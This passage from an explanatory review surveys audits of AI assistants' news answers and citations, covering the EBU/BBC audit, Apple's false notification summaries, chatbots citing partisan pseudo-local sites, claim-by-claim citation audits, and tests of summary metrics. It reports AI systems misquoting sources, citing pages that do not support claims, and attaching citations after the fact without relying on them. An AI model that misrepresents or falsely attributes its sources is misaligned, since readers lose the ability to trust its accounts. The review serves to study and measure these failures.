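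The graders may have applied different standards. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and for missing context it ranged from 4% to 24%. The quality of the assistants' answers probably varied by language, and each broadcaster graded only about 120 core answers. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably also contributed to the variation, but they don't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

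Each broadcaster's project team reviewed every significant issue its journalists had flagged, to confirm that the evidence was clear. This would remove false alarms but would not find problems the journalists had missed. They could easily have missed some, since some journalists reported spending several hours on a single answer.

The broadcasters also have a stake in the result. They want prominent links to their work and more control over how AI companies use it, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. CBC/Radio-Canada, whose English and French services took part, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* quotes the German broadcaster's director general, Barbara Massing, who argues that publishers cannot keep producing high-quality journalism without proper attribution.

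This doesn't cast much doubt on the individual examples, which anyone can compare with the cited articles, but it could have influenced which faults seemed significant. A false suggestion that SVT opposes Orbán is very serious for SVT, but less so for someone who only wanted to learn about Hungarian politics.

The journalists also did not grade newspaper explainers or search results on the same scale, so the audit cannot show whether someone who asked a chatbot ended up worse informed than someone who looked elsewhere.

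### Changes since the first BBC test

*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) describes a smaller test of the same four assistants that the BBC had run in December 2024. The BBC gave the assistants access to its website and had journalists who were experts in each topic review the answers, and it found significant issues in 51% of them (Owen, 2025). According to the trade publication Advanced Television (2025), 19% of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. The 13% is a share of quotations, so it is not directly comparable with the later audit's 12%, which is a share of answers containing quotations.

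The EBU and BBC compared the 362 answers from the first round with the 237 that BBC journalists graded in the second. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, the share with insufficient context from 22% to 13%, and the share that confused opinion with fact from 12% to 3%. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

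The assistants may have improved, but the questions had also changed. The organisers of the second round had to choose questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. However, the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which could have hidden some improvement. Gemini's rate of significant problems with context fell from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's stayed at about 24%.

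The results for individual products are now out of date. When the audit came out in October 2025, OpenAI had already replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The EBU said at the time that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

Audits by other organisations in 2026 still found many errors, especially on elections. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved only bias or sources, which are harder to judge objectively.

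Werdmuller's *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* describes a test with 75 questions about the 2026 Scottish election, in which 44.4% of answers were at least partly wrong. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* is more positive about accuracy, reporting that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do. If that pattern holds generally, audits that count only false statements will overstate how much the answers have improved for readers.

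### Tracing a passage or a photograph

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the narrower skill of identifying the article an excerpt came from. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, including two versions each of Perplexity and Grok, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

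ChatGPT Search was completely right 28% of the time and completely wrong 57% of the time, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. Perplexity had the lowest error rate of the tools tested, at 37%. The tools seldom declined to answer when they couldn't answer accurately, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

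A wrong answer in this test is a misattribution, though some errors matter more to publishers than to readers. If a tool links to another website's copy of an article, the reader may still see the same text, but the original publisher loses the visit. An invented link leaves the reader with nothing to check. Few people ask chatbots to identify excerpts, so the error rates don't show how often ordinary answers contain wrong citations. The test also didn't measure whether the tools described the articles fairly.

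Chatbots made the same kind of mistake with pictures in the Tow Center's test on agency photographs, and Grok did so when asked about al-Qattaa's photograph. Pictures are harder to trace than text because there is no exact phrase to search for.

### Apple's notification summaries

An AI summary can also misrepresent a news organisation without anyone asking a question. In December 2024, Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones and other Apple devices, condensed several BBC News alerts into one. The summary included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. The other two items in the summary were accurate. A few weeks earlier, the same feature had shortened a *New York Times* alert to "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued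 a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

Both summaries appeared under the news organisation's name. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple promised to make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Later that month, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It restored the feature later in 2025, with a warning that summaries may change a headline's meaning.

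A support check should have caught both errors, since a warrant does not imply an arrest and none of the BBC's alerts reported that Mangione had shot himself. A warning label only tells readers that the summary might be wrong, so they still have to open the article to find out.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

An answer can represent an article accurately and still mislead readers about who published it. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how chatbots treat "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length from their article in *Politico Magazine*. The analysts asked seven chatbots questions based on recent coverage of the US midterm elections by six left-leaning and six right-leaning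 sites.

Of the 168 answers, 48.2%, which works out to 81, cited at least one of these sites. Only one of those answers disclosed that a cited site was partisan. In 13 answers, the text named only partisan sites as sources, although a list at the end included other links.

An AI assistant can mislead readers by omitting who is behind a source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives two examples from Alaska, where local reporters found that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. An answer could correctly summarise an article from either site and pass any check against the article's text, but the reader would still believe that a local newspaper had reported it.

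The analysts built their questions from the partisan sites' own stories, which made those sites more likely to appear, so the 48.2% rate does not apply to election questions in general. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of chatbots that cited Kremlin-linked websites, found that such citations can reflect a lack of credible coverage of the topic. The same could easily happen with a local election that few real newspapers cover. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning sites had published far more often, which might explain some of the imbalance.

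Comparisons between the chatbots are also weak, because each answered only 24 questions. ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 17 answers and Grok in seven, which is probably a real difference. Perplexity and Copilot each cited them in 13 and Claude in 12, but a gap of one answer is too small to be meaningful.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Novaknown, the company sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard is also launching a news chatbot that uses only sources it has rated as reliable. The ratings are NewsGuard's own judgements, but others can easily check whether an answer disclosed a site's political connections.

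Two news organisations found similar problems with other sites a month later. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), published by the American broadcaster NPR, reported that ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news when asked about competitive congressional races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers, about half of those NPR tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. A site that covers only one candidate can't show that his plan is more detailed than his rivals', so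 a careful support check might have flagged that claim. The same check would have had no grounds to flag a plain description of McCann's plan, though readers would still have needed to know about the site.

The *Washington Post* tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site run by one man. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that 22% of ChatGPT's answers and 75% of Copilot's cited the site. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests, so an audit's results can go out of date within a single election campaign.

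In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on foreign propaganda. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots failed less often than search engines, and that they cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Running the partisan-site questions through search engines as well would show how much of the problem is specific to chatbots.

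## Claim-by-claim audits of AI citations

The journalists who graded news answers checked the citations by hand. Researchers have audited far more citations by having a language model compare each claim with its cited page. The shares of unsupported claims they report range from about one in nine to more than half, partly because their definitions of a good citation differ.

### Four questions about a citation

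A reader could ask four things about a citation:

- Existence: is there such a work or web page?
- Support: does it state or imply the sentence that cites it?
- Fair representation: does the sentence leave readers with a conclusion that the work as a whole supports?
- Reliance: did the model use the work to write the sentence, or attach it afterwards?

Suppose a trial gave 400 people with back pain either a new drug or a placebo. The drug group had less pain after one week, but the groups did not differ after three months, which was the trial's main outcome. Someone asks a chatbot whether the drug helps, and it answers, "In a trial of 400 people, the drug reduced back pain after one week," and cites the trial. The citation passes on existence and support, because the trial is real and found what the chatbot says it found. It fails on fair representation, because a person with long-term back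 pain would probably conclude that the drug is worth taking, which the full results give little reason to believe.

The citation might also fail on reliance. The chatbot could have taken the sentence from the manufacturer's press release and then linked to the trial as a more respectable-looking source, and a reader couldn't tell this from the answer.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health information, has a similar list, and its last item is whether the source suits the reader's situation. For example, a chatbot could describe a trial in adults accurately and still not help the parent of a sick child.

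### What an existence check covers

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references. Its system compares each reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifier with the scholarly record, and classifies a reference as fake if any of these clearly doesn't match. It doesn't check what the cited work says.

Two other audits also tested only whether references exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in scientific papers. They subtracted the share that had been untraceable before chatbots and estimated that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections in 2025. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references without letting them search, and found no match for 11.4% to 56.8% of them, depending on the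 model. The back-pain trial would pass all three checks regardless of the claim it was cited for, because the trial is real.

A true sentence can also cite a source that doesn't exist. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI-written financial report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but linked to a page that the researchers couldn't find, even in the Internet Archive.

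### Citation recall and precision

Audits usually score support with a method from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The method uses an entailment model to make the judgements for its two measures.

Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.

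Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. For a sentence s with a set of cited passages C, a passage c is irrelevant if both of these hold:

c alone does not entail s
C without c still entails s

The invented answer below about the back-pain drug has three sentences and four citations to passages A, B and C. Passage A gives the size of the trial and the result after one week. Passage B explains common causes of back pain, and passage C reports that one hospital has started prescribing the drug.

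| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial tested the drug on 400 people with back pain. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| After one week, people taking it had less pain than those taking a placebo. | A and B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| Most doctors now prescribe it. | C | 0 | C: 0 |

Citation recall = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67
Citation precision = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.50

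Passage B scores 0 because A supports the second sentence without it. If A and B had each contained half of what the sentence needed, both would have scored 1, since removing either would have left the sentence only partly supported. The rule penalizes a passage that confirms only part of a sentence when another passage covers all of it, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

If an editor deleted the third sentence and the citation to B, recall and precision would both rise to 1, but the answer would still omit the three-month result. The entailment model might never receive that result, because ALCE splits its sources into 100-word passages.

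A system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it finds and citing it, so Gao and colleagues designed ALCE to also measure fluency and whether the answer covers the expected facts. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) reviews later versions of the method, which replace the entailment model with an LLM judge or score atomic claims instead of sentences.

### Google's AI Overviews

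In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited the claims in the summaries above Google's search results. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States in 19 categories. They ran each search in a fresh automated browser so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results.

Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. Searches phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, and other searches 9.5%. About half the searches were about sport, so the sample reflects what was in the news that spring, not everything people ask Google.

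The researchers then downloaded the cited pages, except those on social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which often block automated visitors. A typical overview cited eight pages. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into atomic claims, about 13 on average, and reworded them so that each made sense on its own.

Two annotators checked the model's claim extraction on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims had a fault, such as an unclear pronoun. But the model missed 273 facts, about a sixth of the total, so the audit did not cover them.

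For the support check, the same model received an overview's claims and the full text of every readable page the overview cited. It gave each of 98,020 claims one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The support is broader or less specific than the claim | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
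| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page contains the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the headline figure of 11.0% unsupported claims. "Omitted" means that the claim is missing from the cited pages, not that the overview left something out, so the paper's finding that omission is the most common failure is about claims the overview added. The audit did not check for misleading omissions.

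To validate the model's labels, two people judged 100 claims, 20 for each label. They agreed closely (kappa 0.94), and their final labels matched the model's in 98 cases. They confirmed all 60 unsupported verdicts in the sample. The evidence on accepted claims is thinner, because these make up 89% of all claims but only 40 of the 100 checked. Both of the model's errors were in this group, and both times it rated the support too highly. If both claims were actually unsupported, and the same share of all accepted claims (2 in 40) were too, the true rate of unsupported claims would be between 15% and 16%.

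Other problems mean the true rate could be lower. More than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one social media or video page, which the model couldn't read. If those pages supported every such claim, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather pages also changed after Google wrote an overview but before the researchers downloaded them. Mainly for this reason, only 48.2% of claims in the "Climate" category counted as supported, so the true rate could be below even 5.3%.

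The rate of unsupported claims also depends on how "Vague" claims are treated. They count as supported, and counting them all as unsupported would raise the rate from 11.0% to 15.4%. For example, one overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the show's usual length. In this minor case, the overview applied genuine information to the wrong event, and the model labelled the claim "Vague".

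A claim also passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, so a reader who clicks the link beside a claim that passed may not find support for it there.

### Overviews on medical questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule that counted only the pages attached to a statement as possible support for it. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations, and got an overview for 96.4% of them.

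The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. They used an open classifier called HallOumi to check each sentence against the cited pages, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. Of the 12,175 statements they could score, 47.1% passed. Another 4,996 statements, 20.8% of all statements in the overviews, were factual claims with no citation.

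HallOumi turned out to be too strict. People checked 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support that it had missed. It recognised 76.1% of the supported statements and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. A standard correction uses these two rates:

corrected share = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The corrected share of supported statements is 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction rests on only 100 statements. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages recommended this.

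The two audits of the same product give very different results:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending topics | Detailed medical questions |
| Unit checked | One fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that count as support | Any page the overview cites | Only pages attached to the statement |
| Unreadable pages | The claim may count as unsupported | The statement is left out unless a readable page supports it |
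| Supported | 89.0% | 56.7% after correction |

To explain the gap, Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and the different checking model. The medical subject alone is unlikely to explain it, because health scored highest in the earlier audit, with 94.8% of claims supported, though that category had only 74 overviews. The rule about which pages count probably matters a good deal. Scoring one set of overviews under both rules would show how much, but neither team did this.

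The medical audit also tested whether support from cited sources predicts a good answer. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against HealthBench's lists of points that physicians expect in each answer and errors they want it to avoid. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content, rather than stated errors, accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for these questions made at least one. One such claim is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

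The share of supported statements in an overview had almost no correlation with its combined score for accuracy and completeness (0.01, where 1 would be perfect). Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. Errors by HallOumi would make any real relation look weaker, and short, simple questions did show a faint correlation (0.06). Even so, a reader who checked the links would have learned almost nothing about whether the overview met the physicians' standards.

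The low completeness score doesn't show that four fifths of the important content was missing in a misleading way. The physicians wrote their lists for somewhat longer chatbot replies, and many of the omissions may be harmless. The physicians also based their lists on what a patient should know rather than on what the cited pages contained.

### Rates per answer and rates per claim

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used their system, SourceCheckup, to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

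*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the first version of the study, used GPT-4 to check citations, and GPT-4's judgments matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The models it tested are now old, so its percentages are mostly useful as a baseline.

The figure of 50% to 90% is a share of answers, while Google's 11% is a share of claims, so the two aren't directly comparable. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 41.9% of overviews had every claim supported, so 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim, which is within SourceCheckup's range. Long answers do worse on a per-answer measure simply because they contain more claims that could be unsupported.

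### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research tasks. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. An LLM judge made the last two decisions. These are the results for six of the models:

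| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links to see whether they look right will nearly always be satisfied, even when the cited page doesn't support the sentence. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, but in both the Claude Opus and GPT-5 families the later version did worse at citing pages that support its claims, so the problem may not have gone away.

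Support also fell as the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which source each fact came from.

The scoring method could explain part of this. The judge compared a sentence with each of its cited pages separately, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail on both, whereas ALCE would join the pages and pass it. Agents that read more pages probably write more such sentences. The parser also applied a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, though the model may not have meant the citation to cover them. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often the judge was right.

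Other tests of deep-research agents found fewer failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, where the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their tasks from the same benchmark, so the tasks alone can't explain why they found more failures. *Deep FinResearch Bench* reports that readers cannot verify 10% to 20% of claims from the citations. In one case, a report stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the authority's page it cited gave the date as 3 November.

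*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark from November, has a judge decide separately whether the original citation supports a claim and whether any evidence does. The judge may not use extra sources to make up for a bad citation, and must preserve conditions, dates, denominators and qualifications. This should catch a sentence that drops a limit on a finding. However, the benchmark only checks claims that appear in the report, so it does not check for results the report omits.

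### Real papers behind false claims

The nearest thing to a test of fair representation comes from research on health misinformation. *Missci* (2024) contains 208 false health claims that misrepresent real scientific publications. For each one, the dataset sets out an accurate premise from the study, the false claim, and at least one fallacious premise that a person would need to get from one to the other. *MisSynth* (2025), a later project that uses the dataset, expresses this formally. With P for the accurate premise, F for the fallacious ones and c for the claim:

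P alone does not imply c
P and F together imply c

In one case, the claim was about a treatment's effectiveness in people, but researchers had observed an effect only in cell cultures. The fallacious premise is roughly that what works in cell cultures also works in people. A model receives the accurate premise, the claim and a summary of the relevant part of the study. It must then write out the fallacious premise and choose the type of fallacy from nine classes. The dataset's successor, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), aims to tie these fallacies to evidence from the misused publications.

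This test comes closer to the problem than a yes-or-no support check because the model has to explain how a real finding leads to a wrong conclusion. But the claims are false, so a good support check of the whole paper should reject them. The sentence about the back-pain drug is true, so it wouldn't qualify for the dataset. All 208 claims are misrepresentations, and the model is told this in advance, so the test can't show whether it would wrongly flag a fair citation.

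Benchmarks from 2026 grade distorted citations more finely. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) compares a sentence in a scientific paper with the full text of the work it cites, then assigns the sentence to one of six categories. Four cover major errors: the cited work is on another topic, doesn't discuss the point, gives different details or states the opposite. A fifth, "partially supported", covers sentences that generalise too far or overstate the strength of a finding. Many of the broad conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee found in AI summaries would fit this fifth category.

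The sixth category is "accurate", for a sentence that matches "the corresponding statement" in the cited work without changing its scope or strength. The back-pain sentence does this, so it would count as accurate despite omitting the three-month result. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a miscitation as a reference that contradicts its claim or doesn't support it. The survey of deception by Shi and colleagues has a category for "real citations used out of context", but the two definitions above cover these only when the sentence itself goes beyond the source.

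### Whether the model used the source

A model can cite a source that supports its answer without having relied on that source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation: the model answers from prior knowledge, then looks for a source that fits. They found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, meaning the model had not genuinely relied on the cited source.

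A support check can't detect whether an answer was drawn from the source it cites, as an experiment in ALCE shows. ChatGPT answered questions without receiving any documents, and a search program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. About 27% of the sentences had support from the attached passage, compared with 74% when ChatGPT was given five passages to work from. The citations in that 27% would pass a support check, although ChatGPT wrote the sentences without the passages.

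*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats and improves the test that Wallat and colleagues used. A model first answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copy four words from a sentence in the answer, add them to a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence, and ask again. If the citation moves to the altered passage, they conclude that the model was matching words rather than tracking where its answer came from.

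In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the citation moved for 9.1% to 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one in seven, though the combined rate is nearer one in eight. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, the rate was 2.9%.

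They also ran the test without the added words, to see how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. In one version, the altered passage was one the model had already cited for another sentence. It appeared among the citations 100% of the time without the added words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the added words did not make citation more likely.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents built from the same model. The agents' developers had trained them by rewarding correct final answers, but this did not make their citations more faithful. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

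The test measures how easily added words can redirect a citation, so its rate could be too high or too low as an estimate of the share of ordinary citations that a model didn't rely on. A passage that now contains "Heath Ledger plays the" offers some support for the answer, so citing it is a poor choice but not an absurd one. A citation that doesn't change may still be an afterthought if the original passage remained the best match.

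Reliance is harder to test in a commercial product because outsiders usually can't edit the passages a model receives. Agnoli and colleagues suspected that Google's overviews might sometimes find their citations after writing the answer, which would help explain why support and accuracy were unrelated, but they could not tell from their data whether this happened.

### Which questions the percentages answer

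Nearly all the published percentages for AI search products and research agents measure whether the cited source supports the claim. The rules for judging support differ enough to change the result severalfold. Audits of invented references and tests of working links measure whether the source exists. The figures on whether a system relied on a source come from experiments with altered passages, and they don't show how often commercial products cite sources they didn't use.

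None of these percentages measures whether an answer represents its sources fairly. For a deployed product, the physicians' completeness scores come closest because they account for what an answer leaves out, but they don't compare the answer with the work it cites. A direct test would measure the interpretation gap between the cited sentence and the full source. A large gap would count against the citation even if the source supported every word.

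## Experiments that test the metrics themselves

Most current metrics do not reliably catch misleading uses of genuine material. Language models prompted to look for missing facts do better, especially when they first list the source's facts and then search for each one, but they still miss many important omissions. The evidence comes from experiments that test whether a metric's score reflects known faults in a text, which people have labelled or the researchers have created.

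### Summaries made only of copied sentences

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) tested metrics on summaries that contain no new wording. Sixteen systems had produced 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles by copying whole or partial sentences in their original order. Human annotators found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of the summaries, although a sentence-by-sentence check should pass nearly all of them.

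| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "that" or "he" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete reference | Such a word refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect link | Two passages now seem connected in a way they were not | 1.1% |
| Incomplete link | A word such as "but" has lost the passage it responds to | 10.7% |
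| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

One article reported that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash on Mount Everest and that an Indian army team planned to collect some of it. One summary skipped the sentences about the trash and went straight from the fact that most climbers fail to reach the summit to a sentence beginning "That's why", so the failures seemed to be the reason for the expedition. Another joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although they had died trying to climb the mountain.

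Many of the other problems would confuse readers without misleading them. A reader of a summary that opens with "But they do leave their trash" will probably notice that something is missing. The 4.9% in the last row comes closest to misleading omission and was also the hardest to label. At least one of two annotators called 149 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 79, even after a second look at the cases where they differed.

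Zhang and colleagues then compared these labels with five existing metrics. The table shows how each metric correlates with the number of problem types in a summary and with the "misleading" label alone.

| Metric | All problems | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 (word overlap with a human summary) | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| FactCC | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DAE (entailment of grammatical links between words) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
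| QuestEval | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| ExtEval | 0.54 | 0.04 |

ExtEval is the metric that the researchers proposed in response. It adds four parts:

ExtEval = wrong reference + missing reference + broken link + |summary sentiment − source sentiment|

Each of the first three terms is 1 if a program detects the problem and 0 otherwise. For example, the program finds a wrong reference by comparing what each pronoun refers to in the article and in the summary. The last term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much more positive or negative the summary is than the article.

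ExtEval had by far the best overall correlation, but it was no better than the older metrics at finding misleading summaries. This weakness had little effect on the overall correlation because only 79 of the 578 problem labels were for misleading information. ExtEval's sentiment term alone was slightly better at finding misleading summaries, with a correlation of 0.14. That is still weak, probably because a summary can mislead readers without being more negative or positive than its source.

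All these summaries came from systems that predate today's chatbots. But *CHI* (2026) finds the same weakness in MiniCheck, a much newer checker, which passes copied sentences almost automatically. In one example, MiniCheck accepts a financial summary that omits the money a bank had set aside for bad loans. *CHI* proposes a metric that compares names, relations and quantities instead. Its rankings of 16 summarization systems matched human ratings better than MiniCheck's did (a correlation of 0.66, against 0.41), but its scores for individual summaries barely correlated with human ratings (0.08, against 0.38).

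### Stories in which the attacker disappears

Rewriting gives a model more ways to mislead than copying does. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) turn 2,000 English news articles into summaries and into stories of about 200 words. Each story had one of 12 narrators, such as a victim, a perpetrator, a journalist or a neutral observer. The models declined 74 requests, leaving 1,926 stories. The researchers released the results as ReTold-2k.

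The two models that had not written a text compared it with the article and looked for six kinds of distortion. When they found one, they also judged whether the narrator's perspective warranted it. A victim's account, for instance, may leave out something the victim could not have known. Summaries have no narrator, so every distortion in a summary counted as unwarranted. The table shows how often the judges found unwarranted distortions.

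| Distortion | Example or definition | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing actor | "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned" | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Role reversal | The perpetrator takes the victim's place | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Causal fading | "Died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths" | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Claim laundering | Something "police said" becomes plain fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
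| Selective omission | Important content is missing, beyond what the length requires | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented addition | The text contains facts or opinions that the article does not | 41.7% | 54.6% |

Park and colleagues group vanishing actor, role reversal and causal fading together as "accountability distortion" because all three change who did what to whom. These distortions were rare in summaries and much more common in stories. Length may explain some of the difference, since the stories averaged 194 words and the summaries 304, so the stories had less room to explain causes. The judges differed widely in strictness, so the contrast between the columns is more reliable than any single percentage.

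In one case, an article from Cagliari, Italy, reported that a man had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and had then allegedly raped her. GPT-5.4 mini, retelling it as a neutral observer, wrote that the man invited the woman over to discuss their past relationship, and continued, "As the conversation progressed, it escalated into an alleged sexual assault." Every clause has a subject and an active verb, but the retelling presents the conversation, rather than the man, as what led to the assault. Both judges flagged a vanishing actor and considered it unwarranted.

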